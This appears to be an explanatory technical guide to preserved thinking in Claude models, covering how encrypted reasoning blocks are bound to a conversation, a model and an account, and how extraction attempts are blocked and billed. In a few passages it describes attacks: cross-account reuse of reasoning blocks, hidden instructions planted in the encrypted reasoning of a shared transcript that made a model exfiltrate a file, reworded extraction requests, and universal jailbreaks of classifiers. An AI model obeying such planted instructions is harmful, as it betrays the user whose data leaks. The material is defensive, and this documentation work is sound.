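Summaries are also weak evidence about what Claude didn't consider. If a summary doesn't mention a security risk, Claude may have overlooked the risk, or it may have examined it in a paragraph that the summariser dropped. When a summary contains a false statement, the developer can't tell whether Claude or the summariser made the mistake.

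Full traces would remove the uncertainty that the summariser adds, but Anthropic's 2025 warning that the text might not reflect the model's actual reasoning would still apply. A developer can test what influenced Claude more directly by changing the input. If they suspect that Claude relied on an outdated comment when fixing code, they can delete the comment, run the task several times and see whether the fix changes.

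## How preserved thinking ties reasoning to a conversation, a model and an account

Until the summer of 2026, Claude's encrypted thinking blocks also worked outside the conversation, model and account that had produced them, and outsiders could get Claude to reveal the blocks' contents. Preserved thinking limits this reuse. The prefix check ties a block to its conversation, and other rules restrict which models can read it and, for some models, which accounts can use it.

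In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and found the same weakness at all three companies. Blocks worked in other conversations and other users' accounts, and often in other models from the same company. Of the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced blocks that did not work in the others. The cryptographer Matthew Green had shown in May that blocks could be reused out of context, but by his account the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. All three acknowledged the later report, and the researchers' method then stopped working.

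### The prefix check

A thinking block's prefix is everything that comes before it in the conversation: the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages. Whenever a request sends thinking blocks back to a model with preserved thinking, the server checks that each block's prefix hasn't changed since Claude wrote the block. If it hasn't, Claude can use the reasoning. Any change makes every block after it fail the check.

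For example, a user asks the weather assistant about the weather in Paris, and Claude reasons in block B1 and answers. The user then asks whether to pack a coat, and Claude reasons in block B2 and answers. When the user asks a third question, the developer's program sends the whole conversation again, including both blocks.

B1's prefix consists of the system prompt, the tools and the first question. B2's prefix also includes Claude's first answer and the second question. The effect of a change therefore depends on where it is:

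| What the program does before sending the third request | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the third question at the end | Valid | Valid |
| Edits the second question | Valid | Fails |
| Edits Claude's first answer | Valid | Fails |
| Edits the first question | Fails | Fails |
| Edits the system prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Adds a tool to the tools list | Fails | Fails |

Adding a new message at the end never invalidates a block because no existing block comes after it. Editing the second question leaves B1 valid because Claude wrote B1 before the user asked that question. The system prompt comes before both blocks, so editing it invalidates both.

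Even a harmless edit fails the check. If the system prompt contains the current time and the program updates it for each request, every earlier block fails. The same happens if a program inserts a reminder before the user's question and removes it on the next request. If a program shortens an old tool result to save space during a long task, all the reasoning Claude wrote after that result fails.

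Leaving out a thinking block can also break the prefix. Between finished turns, developers may omit old blocks, but not a block between two that they keep. If the conversation had a third block, B3, the program could send B2 and B3, or B3 alone, but not B1 and B3 without B2.

The check only covers what comes before a block. It can't stop a user from adding a new message that asks Claude to repeat its earlier reasoning, because every conversation continues through new messages. Panfilov and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of encrypted reasoning. The server must decrypt earlier reasoning before the model can use it, so keeping that reasoning secret depends on how well the model resists requests for it. Anthropic relies on refusals and classifiers to deal with such requests.

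### What happens when a block fails

By default, where Anthropic enforces the check, the API rejects the whole request with a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, the error message describes the block as "bound to a different conversation" and may include what changed, such as the system prompt or the tools list. Resending the same request produces the same error because its conversation still differs from the original.

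Developers can instead set a field called `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to "drop_block", which makes the API drop the blocks that fail. This currently also requires a beta header. With this setting, if the program had edited the second question in the example, the API would remove B2, keep B1 and process the request. Claude would still have both of its earlier answers, but not the reasoning behind the second. Claude may have to redo some of that reasoning, which can use more tokens.

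The response lists the dropped blocks in a field called `input_transformations`. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, explains how to read the list. An entry marked `prefix_binding_mismatch` means the program changed the conversation, which the developer probably wants to fix. An entry marked `model_binding_mismatch` means the current model isn't allowed to read the block, which is normal after switching models.

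An error and a dropped block have much the same effect on a distiller, because in both cases Claude never sees the old reasoning in the altered conversation. The difference matters more to ordinary developers, because an error stops their product but alerts them to the problem. If blocks are dropped instead, the product keeps running, and developers can miss a mistake that makes it slower and more expensive.

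A separate error occurs if a program cuts off, alters or empties a block's signature. The server then can't verify the block, and the "drop_block" setting doesn't help. According to the Anthropic guide, the message for this error differs from the other one in that it doesn't mention a different conversation.

### An illustration of how the check could work

Anthropic has not published the cryptography behind the prefix check. The sketch below illustrates one way to build such a check. It draws on a proposal by Panfilov and colleagues to include the user, the conversation and its history in the protected data.

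The main ingredient is a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Let S be the system prompt, T the tools, U₁ and U₂ the user's first two questions, and A₁ Claude's first answer. The server could compute one fingerprint for each block:

h₁ = H(S, T, U₁)

h₂ = H(S, T, U₁, A₁, U₂)

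It would then encrypt the reasoning in each block, r₁ or r₂, together with its fingerprint, using a secret key k that only Anthropic holds:

signature₁ = Encₖ(r₁, h₁)

signature₂ = Encₖ(r₂, h₂)

When the blocks come back, the server decrypts them, recomputes the fingerprints from the conversation in the new request and compares them with the stored ones. Suppose h₁ was originally 7f3a and h₂ was c41d. (Real fingerprints are much longer.) If the program has edited U₂, the server might now get 09be for the second block, which doesn't match c41d, but it still gets 7f3a for the first. If the program has edited S, neither fingerprint matches.

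With this design, the server doesn't need to store the conversation, because each block contains the information needed to check it. The customer can't replace the old fingerprint with a new one without the key. The server could also put the model name and account identifier in the encrypted package and use them to decide who may read the block.

Anthropic's real system must be more elaborate than this sketch. Its error messages can identify which part changed, while a single fingerprint can only show that something did. The sketch also doesn't detect when a block between two others is missing.

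Anthropic's check also appears to be separate from the encryption. Panfilov and colleagues proposed making the history part of the cryptographic verification, so that changing the history would invalidate the signature. But for some older accounts, Anthropic's API passes a block that fails the prefix check to the model unchanged. The server can evidently still decrypt such a block, which suggests that rejecting it is a policy Anthropic can apply to some accounts and not others.

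The researchers also suggested keeping the reasoning on the provider's server and giving the customer only a random identifier for it. Customers would then have no encrypted reasoning to reuse or leak, but the provider would have to store much more data and run a more complicated system. Anthropic has mostly kept the existing arrangement. Since 2 November, according to its *Release notes*, a beta feature called message threads has let the server hold a conversation between requests. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it can't replace the customer's own copy of a longer conversation.

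### Which models can read whose reasoning

Even if the conversation is unchanged, a model can read only its own thinking blocks and those of certain other models. The table gives Anthropic's current rules for conversations on its own API. Fable and Mythos share a column because, within each generation, they can read each other's blocks.

| Model that wrote the block | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
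|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Can read | No | No | No | No |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Can read | Can read | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Can read | Can read | Can read | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Can read | No | Can read | Can read | No |
| Haiku 5.5 | Can read | No | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines | Can read | Can read | Can read | Can read | Can read |

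Reasoning can generally move up the tiers but not down. Fable 5.2 can read blocks from all the other models in the table, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read its blocks. Anthropic describes this as a restriction on passing reasoning from advanced models to "less capable models with weaker safeguards". If a weaker model could read Fable 5.2's reasoning, a distiller would only have to get past the weaker model's safeguards, and Fable 5.2's resistance would offer little protection.

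Fable 5.1 is an exception, since it can't read blocks from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 even though it belongs to a higher tier. Anthropic's guides don't explain this. Release order alone doesn't explain it either, because Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, which, like the two smaller models, came out after it. Developers who move conversations between models therefore need to check each pair.

The rule has also changed since Anthropic first described it. In its notes for 1 September, Anthropic wrote that blocks from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were preserved only for the model that produced them "or a newer one". Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later, but it can't read Fable 5.1's blocks.

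This rule protects older models less. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines can all read one another's blocks. They could also do this when Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests, but the companies' fixes have since stopped the researchers' method. Opus 5, released in July, was already more restricted. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 can read its blocks, but Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the older models listed above can't.

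Some of the permitted moves work only on certain platforms. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 can read Haiku 5.5's blocks only on Anthropic's API and on the version of Claude that Google manages in its cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's services for using Claude, for example, a conversation that moves from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 loses its earlier reasoning.

### From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back

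Developers may switch models during a conversation to save money. For example, a developer might use Fable 5.1 for the hard parts of a task and the cheaper Opus 5.5 for an easy step in between. In this example on Anthropic's API, each turn produces one thinking block, and the program always sends the complete conversation.

| Turn | Model | Earlier blocks in the request | Blocks the model can use | New block |
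|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 | None | None | F1 |
| 2 | Fable 5.1 | F1 | F1 | F2 |
| 3 | Opus 5.5 | F1, F2 | None | O1 |
| 4 | Fable 5.1 | F1, F2, O1 | F1, F2, O1 | F3 |

In the third turn, the API drops F1 and F2 before passing the conversation to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 receives the user's messages and Fable 5.1's answers, but not the reasoning behind those answers. The request succeeds, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped blocks.

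The API drops blocks only from the model's input for that request. The developer's stored copy still contains F1 and F2 in the fourth turn, so Fable 5.1 can read them again. It can also read O1, because Opus 5.5's reasoning is allowed to move up. O1 remains valid even though F1 and F2 were missing when Opus 5.5 wrote it, because the prefix check doesn't count blocks dropped by the API as changes.

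The reasoning is permanently lost only if the developer's program deletes it. If a program removed F1 and F2 when it switched to Opus 5.5, perhaps because that model couldn't use them, they would be missing when it switched back to Fable 5.1. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep one complete history and let the API determine what each model can read.

Switching models can also delay the discovery of a mistake. Suppose the program edits the first question just before the third turn. The edit invalidates F1 and F2, but the request to Opus 5.5 still goes through, because a block that the current model can't read never causes the 400 error. The error appears only in the fourth turn, when Fable 5.1 could read the two blocks if their prefixes still matched. A developer might then look for the cause in the code for the fourth turn, even though the edit happened before the third.

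Some model switches happen without the developer's program choosing them. For example, if a safety classifier makes one model refuse, another Claude model may answer instead. None of the permitted replacements can read the first model's reasoning, so the replacement works from the visible conversation. When the conversation returns to the first model, it can read both models' reasoning.

### Account binding

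Under account binding, a thinking block from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If any other account sends one of these blocks, the API drops it without an error and Claude answers without that reasoning. The rule began with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and doesn't apply to blocks from Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or earlier models.

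An "account" usually means a whole organisation, so colleagues can generally continue each other's conversations. On Amazon Bedrock it means an AWS account, and on the Google-managed version of Claude it means a Google Cloud project. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, on AWS or on Google Cloud. A company with separate AWS accounts for testing and for its finished product can therefore move conversations between them without losing the reasoning, if both are in the same AWS organisation.

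One purpose of the rule is to protect privacy. Developers often publish transcripts of AI agents at work so that others can study or reproduce the results. They can remove a password from the visible text, but they can't see whether Claude repeated it in its encrypted reasoning. If it did, someone else could have recovered the password from that reasoning before the companies fixed the weakness.

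To measure how common this was, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data. The transcripts contained 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In the decoded reasoning, they found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal data. Sensitive items appeared in 0.3% of the blocks, but because a transcript can have many blocks, 4.9% of transcripts leaked at least one item.

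Some of these leaks were harmless, since much of the personal data came from tests in which researchers had given an agent an invented person's details. The counts probably include some errors because an AI model did the labelling. But real users' sessions alone yielded 62 different API keys and 33 passwords, and a single working key can let a stranger run up charges or read private data.

Cleaning the visible text can leave sensitive items in the hidden reasoning. In a broader count of such items in real users' sessions, 64 out of 704 appeared only in the reasoning. The users may have deleted them from the text before publishing it, or the model may have added them from its memory. Requests to clean up a transcript also repeatedly caused leaks, because the model listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove.

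Account binding prevents a stranger with an unlinked account from having Claude read the thinking blocks in a published Sonnet 5.5 transcript. It doesn't protect Opus 5.5 transcripts in the same way. The researchers recommend removing all thinking blocks before publishing a transcript from an agent that has handled private information. If a developer deletes a secret from the history of a conversation that will continue, Anthropic advises also deleting every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared.

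Account binding also helps against attacks that hide instructions in the encrypted reasoning of a shared transcript, which the researchers showed was possible. In one test, Opus 4.7 continued such a transcript and uploaded a file to the attacker's server every time the file changed. The person who resumed the work would have had no readable text to warn them. If the planted block came from one of the four models with account binding, the API would now drop it when someone in an unlinked account continued the transcript.

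Anthropic's other purpose is to make banning accounts more effective. Distillers who replaced a banned account could previously have taken their saved transcripts to the new one. Now a new account can't use blocks that a banned account collected from the four models. For some models without account binding, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the API may drop a block from another account if the account it came from is no longer in good standing. This measure is weaker because it helps only after Anthropic has identified the account, whereas account binding works from the start.

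### Which accounts the prefix check covers

Whether a changed conversation causes an error depends on the model and the age of the account.

| Model | Released (2026) | Accounts created on or after 31 August | Older accounts | Account binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Enforced | Optional | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Enforced | Optional | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Enforced | Optional | Yes |
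| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Enforced | Optional | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 is missing here because Anthropic's own table omits it.

Enforcement is optional for older accounts. The server runs the prefix check on their requests, but by default it doesn't act on the result, and a block that fails reaches Claude unchanged. Developers with these accounts can turn on enforcement by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` in the request. New accounts can use the same field to choose whether a failed check leads to an error or dropped blocks, but no setting lets them use a block that failed.

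Opting in may help honest developers, though it gives distillers nothing. Since 14 September, Anthropic has let older accounts see which blocks would fail the check without having it enforced. If the request includes the beta header, the response marks each of these blocks as `thinking_mismatch_allowed`. Developers can collect these entries while their product keeps working, fix the code that changes the conversation and then turn on enforcement. Those planning to move to Fable 5.2 have good reason to do this, because the same changes will cause errors there even on older accounts.

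The rule depends on the age of the account on each platform, which may differ from how long a company has been a customer. On Google Cloud, for example, Anthropic applies the rule to individual projects. If a company has used Claude there for years but created a new project in October, the check would presumably apply to Fable 5.1 in the new project but not in the old one.

Whether the check runs also depends on the platform. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* notes that it runs on Anthropic's API and on some cloud platforms. Developers who reach Claude through an intermediary may not be able to predict whether it will be enforced. For Fable 5.1, OpenRouter warns that enforcement depends on which provider handles a request. Some providers already return the error, and others could start at any time, so code that edits earlier messages may work one day and fail the next.

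## Blocking, charging and banning accounts that try to extract reasoning

Preserved thinking can't stop someone from continuing a conversation in the normal way and asking Claude to repeat its earlier reasoning. Anthropic uses a classifier to catch such requests. If someone keeps trying, Anthropic charges them for the blocked requests, tightens their account's usage limits and may ban the account.

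### The two-stage classifier

许 reports that the classifier has two stages and a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but doesn't explain what each stage does. In a typical two-stage design, a check that uses little compute runs on every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only the requests the first one flags. Such a system blocks a request only if both stages flag it.

If the first stage wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08%. But an extraction attempt gets through if either stage misses it, so two stages that each caught 97% of the attempts they examined would together catch about 94%.

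In October, the classifier covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, among others. It matters more for Opus 5 and Fable 5 because they don't have preserved thinking. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* also lists Haiku 5.5 among the models whose safety classifiers can refuse a request, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* adds Fable 5.2. Neither guide lists which classifiers run on each model.

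The classifier has to recognise many versions of the same request. According to 许, it has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Older figures give some idea of how robust those safeguards are. Anthropic wrote in a post on its next generation of "constitutional classifiers", which guard against this kind of weapons misuse, that the first generation had cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack those first classifiers still found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that worked across many queries.

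Blocking 95% of scattered attempts slows a distiller down a lot, because distillation takes thousands of reasoning traces. The same block rate may still allow serious harm from weapons misuse, where a single detailed answer could be enough. A universal jailbreak would largely undo the protection against distillation, because the distiller could use it repeatedly until Anthropic noticed.

### What a blocked user receives

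If the classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, the API returns a response like this one, shortened here:

```json
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "reasoning_extraction",
    "explanation": "..."
  }
}
```

The response to a blocked request has the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the block. In a batch of requests, the API marks the blocked one as "succeeded". The classifier can block an answer partway through, and the developer should then discard the unfinished text. When Claude itself declines a request, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

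Developers can at least see from the category why they got no answer, whereas other safeguards were hidden until Anthropic made them visible in June after an apology, WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

Developers can usually get an answer to a refused request from another Claude model. If they set the `fallbacks` field to "default", the API tries the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. But Anthropic recommends no fallback model for "reasoning_extraction", so the request remains refused. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of trying another model, which fits the rule against passing reasoning to weaker models.

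### What developers may still ask for

Many blocked prompts probably come from developers who have never heard of distillation. Before models reasoned on their own, a common way to improve their answers was to have them write out their thinking first, and old prompts often still include that instruction. Anthropic lists several kinds of wording that commonly lead to a refusal:

- a section for thinking or rough notes that Claude must fill in before it answers
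- a field for reasoning in structured output or in the input to a tool
- a request for Claude's private notes or a running log of its reasoning
- a request for the reasoning word for word or in full

The wording may be in the system prompt, a tool description or a skill (a reusable set of instructions), where the person using the product never sees it.

Suppose a company uses Claude to check expense claims, and its program requires a field called `reasoning` with the description "Write out all your thinking before you decide." The classifier could block every claim, whatever the employee wrote. The company could replace this field with one called `explanation`, where Claude gives the rule that the claim breaks and the receipt that shows it. Claude would then give the grounds for its decision instead of a record of its thinking, and an accountant would probably find the grounds more useful.

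Developers may still ask Claude to explain its answer briefly, back up a result with evidence or recap what it did. Anthropic directs developers who want the reasoning itself to the summaries in thinking blocks.

### How many blocks are mistakes?

Even with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common extraction attempts are.

If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 95% of them, it correctly blocks 950 requests. Both rates are assumptions, not Anthropic's figures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier also wrongly blocks 999 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, so slightly more than half of its 1,949 blocks are mistakes.

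In general, if π is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, s the share of attempts caught and f the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are mistakes is

(1 − π)f / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The result changes a great deal with π, even though the classifier stays the same:

| Extraction attempts per million requests | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
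| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

These are worst cases, because Anthropic puts the rate below 0.1%. At 0.01%, the middle row would have about 100 wrong blocks, or 10% of the total.

A false-positive rate is normally the share of legitimate requests that are blocked, and the table is based on the assumption that Anthropic's is too. If Anthropic instead meant the share of *blocked* requests that were legitimate, the middle row would have at most one wrongly blocked request. Neither 许 nor 杨 says which traffic Anthropic measured or how it decided which requests were legitimate.

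The second point matters for cases like the expense checker. The company isn't trying to distill Claude, but its prompt does ask for Claude's reasoning, which is what the category covers, so Anthropic might count the block as correct. The official false-positive rate could then be very low even if many harmless developers had requests blocked.

Wrongful blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A developer whose prompt contains a phrase that triggers blocking may be blocked constantly, while most others are never blocked. If every legitimate request instead had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, an agent that made 100 requests would have a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful block.

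许 and 杨 give no catch rate for the extraction classifier, and its low false-positive rate doesn't show that it catches much, since a classifier that never blocked anything would have a rate of zero. Anthropic has published both figures for another safeguard. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That false-positive rate is at least ten times the one reported for the extraction classifier, whose mistakes leave a customer without an answer. But the self-assessment method produces an assessment and a priority score for human review, so a mistake may just take up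 some of a reviewer's time.

### Charges for blocked requests

In early June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging on its own API for refusals that arrived before Claude had written anything. According to its guide from that month, these refusals didn't count against rate limits either, so a distiller lost almost no money or quota on failed attempts.

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed the charge for three of its categories, on all platforms:

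| Category | What the classifier looks for | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests for Claude's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| `cyber` | Help with cyberattacks | No |
| `general_harms` | Other violations of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic chose the categories in which it measures few false positives, and 许 gives the threshold as 0.1%. The biology category may have qualified only recently. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. Anthropic may change the list as it continues to measure its classifiers. If a refusal in any category comes partway through an answer, the customer still pays for the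 input and the output already written, as they did before September.

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". Suppose a distiller wants a 12,000-token reasoning trace from Opus 5.5. The request has to include the encrypted trace, so with the rest of the conversation it might come to 15,000 input tokens, which cost $0.06 at $4 per million. If the attempt works, Claude writes out the trace for another $0.24, bringing the total to $0.30.

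Suppose only 5% of attempts work, so the distiller makes 19 failed attempts for each success. If failures are free, a trace still costs $0.30. If each failure costs $0.06, the 19 failures add $1.14, and the trace costs $1.44. For 100,000 traces, the bill rises from $30,000 to $144,000.

A large laboratory could afford that, so the charge alone probably wouldn't stop it. The charge is more effective against someone searching for a new method by trial and error, who may pay for thousands of failures before the first success. Blocked requests now count against rate limits too, so at a 5% success rate, only one in twenty of an account's allowed requests would produce a trace.

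A legitimate customer whose request is blocked by mistake pays the same price. A blocked 2,000-token question on Opus 5.5 would cost less than a cent. A blocked request from an agent with 200,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2 would cost $1.60, at $8 per million tokens before any caching discount. If the company that checks expense claims sent 10,000 claims of 3,000 tokens each to Opus 5.5 before anyone noticed the problem, it would pay $120 and get no answers.

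Anthropic's billing rules make no exception for mistaken blocks. Developers can reduce the risk by counting refusals separately from errors and stopping the program when the same refusal category keeps coming up. Resending the same prompt will usually produce another refusal and another charge.

### Usage limits and bans

Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning also face lower usage limits. 许 doesn't report how many attempts lead to a lower limit, how low the limit goes or how long it lasts.

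Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. An account can still collect a useful amount of data in that time. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which an account making six requests a minute would reach in under two hours. The classifier is therefore important even when bans are quick, because it limits what an account can obtain before the ban.

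Bans are even less useful when a distiller spreads its requests across many accounts. In the July campaign against OpenAI, users averaged about four requests each over two days. An account that makes so few requests has sent most of them before its behaviour looks unusual. To stop such a campaign, a company has to block the individual requests or recognise that the accounts belong together.

A ban can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, especially when many customers reach Claude through one company's account. Since 20 October, companies that resell access or run a platform on Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without affecting the others. Since 21 October, these companies have also been able to look up which of their customers Anthropic has restricted or banned. A reseller that doesn't identify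 its customers risks losing access for all of them because of one distiller.

### Appeals

If the classifier still blocks a reworded request, Anthropic advises the developer to contact support with the request ID. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection includes an article on account warnings and appeals.

An earlier case suggests that appeals can be difficult. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, and the company complained that its only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic later restored access. Tom's Hardware reported that the suspension was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system, and that many other users claimed they had been submitting the same form for months without success. The suspension doesn't seem to have been about distillation, but a company wrongly suspected of distillation could have the same difficulty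 appealing.

Customers in some fields can apply in advance for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives two examples of such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. It names none for reasoning extraction, so researchers who want to study Claude's full reasoning won't find a comparable programme there.

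## What developers have to change in their code

Preserved thinking only breaks programs that edit a conversation's history after Claude has answered. Developers have to check whether their program does this and replace each edit, almost always by leaving everything already sent unchanged and putting the change at the end of the conversation.

### Does the program need changing?

Users of Claude Code, Claude.ai and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, have nothing to do. The same is true if the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, or Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, manages the conversation history. Developers whose own code builds each request should check four things:

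1. The model. Only the seven models with preserved thinking matter, so a program that stays on Opus 5 or Fable 5 can remain as it is.
2. The account. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, edited conversations cause errors for every account. On Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, they do so by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026.
3. The platform. The date that counts is the one on the platform the program uses, which on Microsoft Foundry, as on Google Cloud, is that of the project. Platforms also offer different models. Foundry's Azure-hosted version has the three 5.5 models but no Fable, for example.
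4. The code. A program is at risk if it changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back thinking blocks that come after the change.

A program that only adds to the end of a conversation, or sends single questions without any history, needs no changes.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Mythos 5.1 runs the check. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide from September, says it doesn't, but the current troubleshooting guide lists Mythos 5.1 among the models that can return the error. It is safer to assume that the model runs the check.

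### Auditing the code

Developers often don't know that their program edits its history, because the edit may happen in a library or in a function someone wrote years ago. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends a test that reveals such edits without stopping the program. The developer sends the beta header `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01` and adds this to each request:

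```json
"thinking": {
  "type": "adaptive",
  "block_binding": {"prefix_mismatch_behavior": "drop_block"}
}
```

The developer then runs a session and logs the `input_transformations` field of every response. A short test may miss the problem, so the session should be long enough to trigger compaction and include any reminders, tool changes and model switches that real users would cause. Saving a conversation, reloading it and continuing it is also a useful check.

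The log can contain four kinds of entry, and only some of them call for a fix:

| Entry | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `prefix_binding_mismatch` | The program changed something before the block | Find the edit and replace it |
| `model_binding_mismatch` | The current model can't read the block | Nothing, if the switch was intended |
| `organization_binding_mismatch` | The block came from an unlinked account | Continue the conversation in the original account or a linked one |
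| `thinking_mismatch_allowed` | The block failed the check, but the API let it through | Replace the edit before moving to Fable 5.2 |

Entries of the last kind appear only where the API doesn't enforce the check. To collect them from real traffic, the developer sends the header alone.

The position of the first failed block helps locate the edit. If the first three blocks pass and the fourth fails, the change is between the third and the fourth. If every block fails, the cause is probably the system prompt, the tools list or the first message. Developers can also run the same session with the default setting, "error", because the error message often identifies what changed. Anthropic warns that the message's wording may change, so a program shouldn't depend on it.

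Anthropic advises running the test on the model the program uses now, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, before moving real traffic to Fable 5.2. Programs that use the MCP connector, which fetches lists of tools from outside servers, also need a test on Fable 5.2 unless they set the list in advance. If the list changes between requests, blocks from Fable 5.2 fail the check, while blocks from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 don't.

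An automated test can catch later mistakes. It only needs to check that each request has the same system prompt and tools as the previous one, and that its messages begin with all the previous request's messages. Anthropic's cache diagnostics, which left beta on 23 September, can also help, because an edit that fails the prefix check normally breaks the prompt cache too.

Claude Code can do part of the work. Anthropic supplies a prompt that has it inspect the code that builds a developer's requests. The command `/claude-api migrate` also changes the model name and outdated parameters, then lists what a person still has to verify.

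Once the code is clean, developers have to choose a setting for production. Anthropic recommends "error" if a mismatch could only mean a bug. It regards "drop_block" as a stopgap while developers fix the remaining edits.

### Replacing each kind of edit

Anthropic offers a substitute for each common edit. The platforms below are the ones Anthropic or AWS lists for each feature, but support can differ between models.

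| Old method | Replacement | Beta header | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the system prompt | Appended system message | None | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud |
| Inserting a reminder and deleting it later | Self-clearing system message | `mid-conversation-system-clear-at-2026-08-21` | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock |
| Offering or withdrawing a known tool | Tool change by name | `mid-conversation-tool-changes-2026-07-01` | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock |
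| Adding a new tool or redefining one | Tool definition in a system message | `inline-tools-2026-09-15` | Claude API |
| Summarising old turns in the program | On-demand compaction | `compact-2026-09-04` | Claude API |
| Changing effort for the whole request | Per-message effort | `mid-conversation-output-config-2026-07-01` | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud |

All but the appended system message are in beta, so their details may still change.

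#### Instructions and reminders

The weather assistant from earlier has "use Celsius" in its system prompt. Suppose a user switches to Fahrenheit halfway through a conversation. The old program would have rewritten the system prompt and invalidated every thinking block. The new one leaves the prompt alone and adds a message after the user's latest question:

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": "The user has switched the display to Fahrenheit."
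}
```

Claude gives this message priority over the original system prompt from that point on. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the message also ranks above anything the user writes, so the program should never copy web pages or tool results into it. Anthropic suggests stating a fact, as this message does, rather than ordering Claude to ignore the user, because Claude resists instructions that seem to work against the user.

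The message must come straight after either a user message, which can carry tool results, or an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. Only an assistant turn may follow it. The API returns a 400 error if the message is placed anywhere else.

Reminders need a slightly different message. Many programs insert a note such as "Keep this reply to one sentence" and delete it on the next request, so that copies don't pile up. The deletion counts as an edit, which a self-clearing message avoids:

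```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "clear_at": "next_user_message",
  "content": "Keep this reply to one sentence."
}
```

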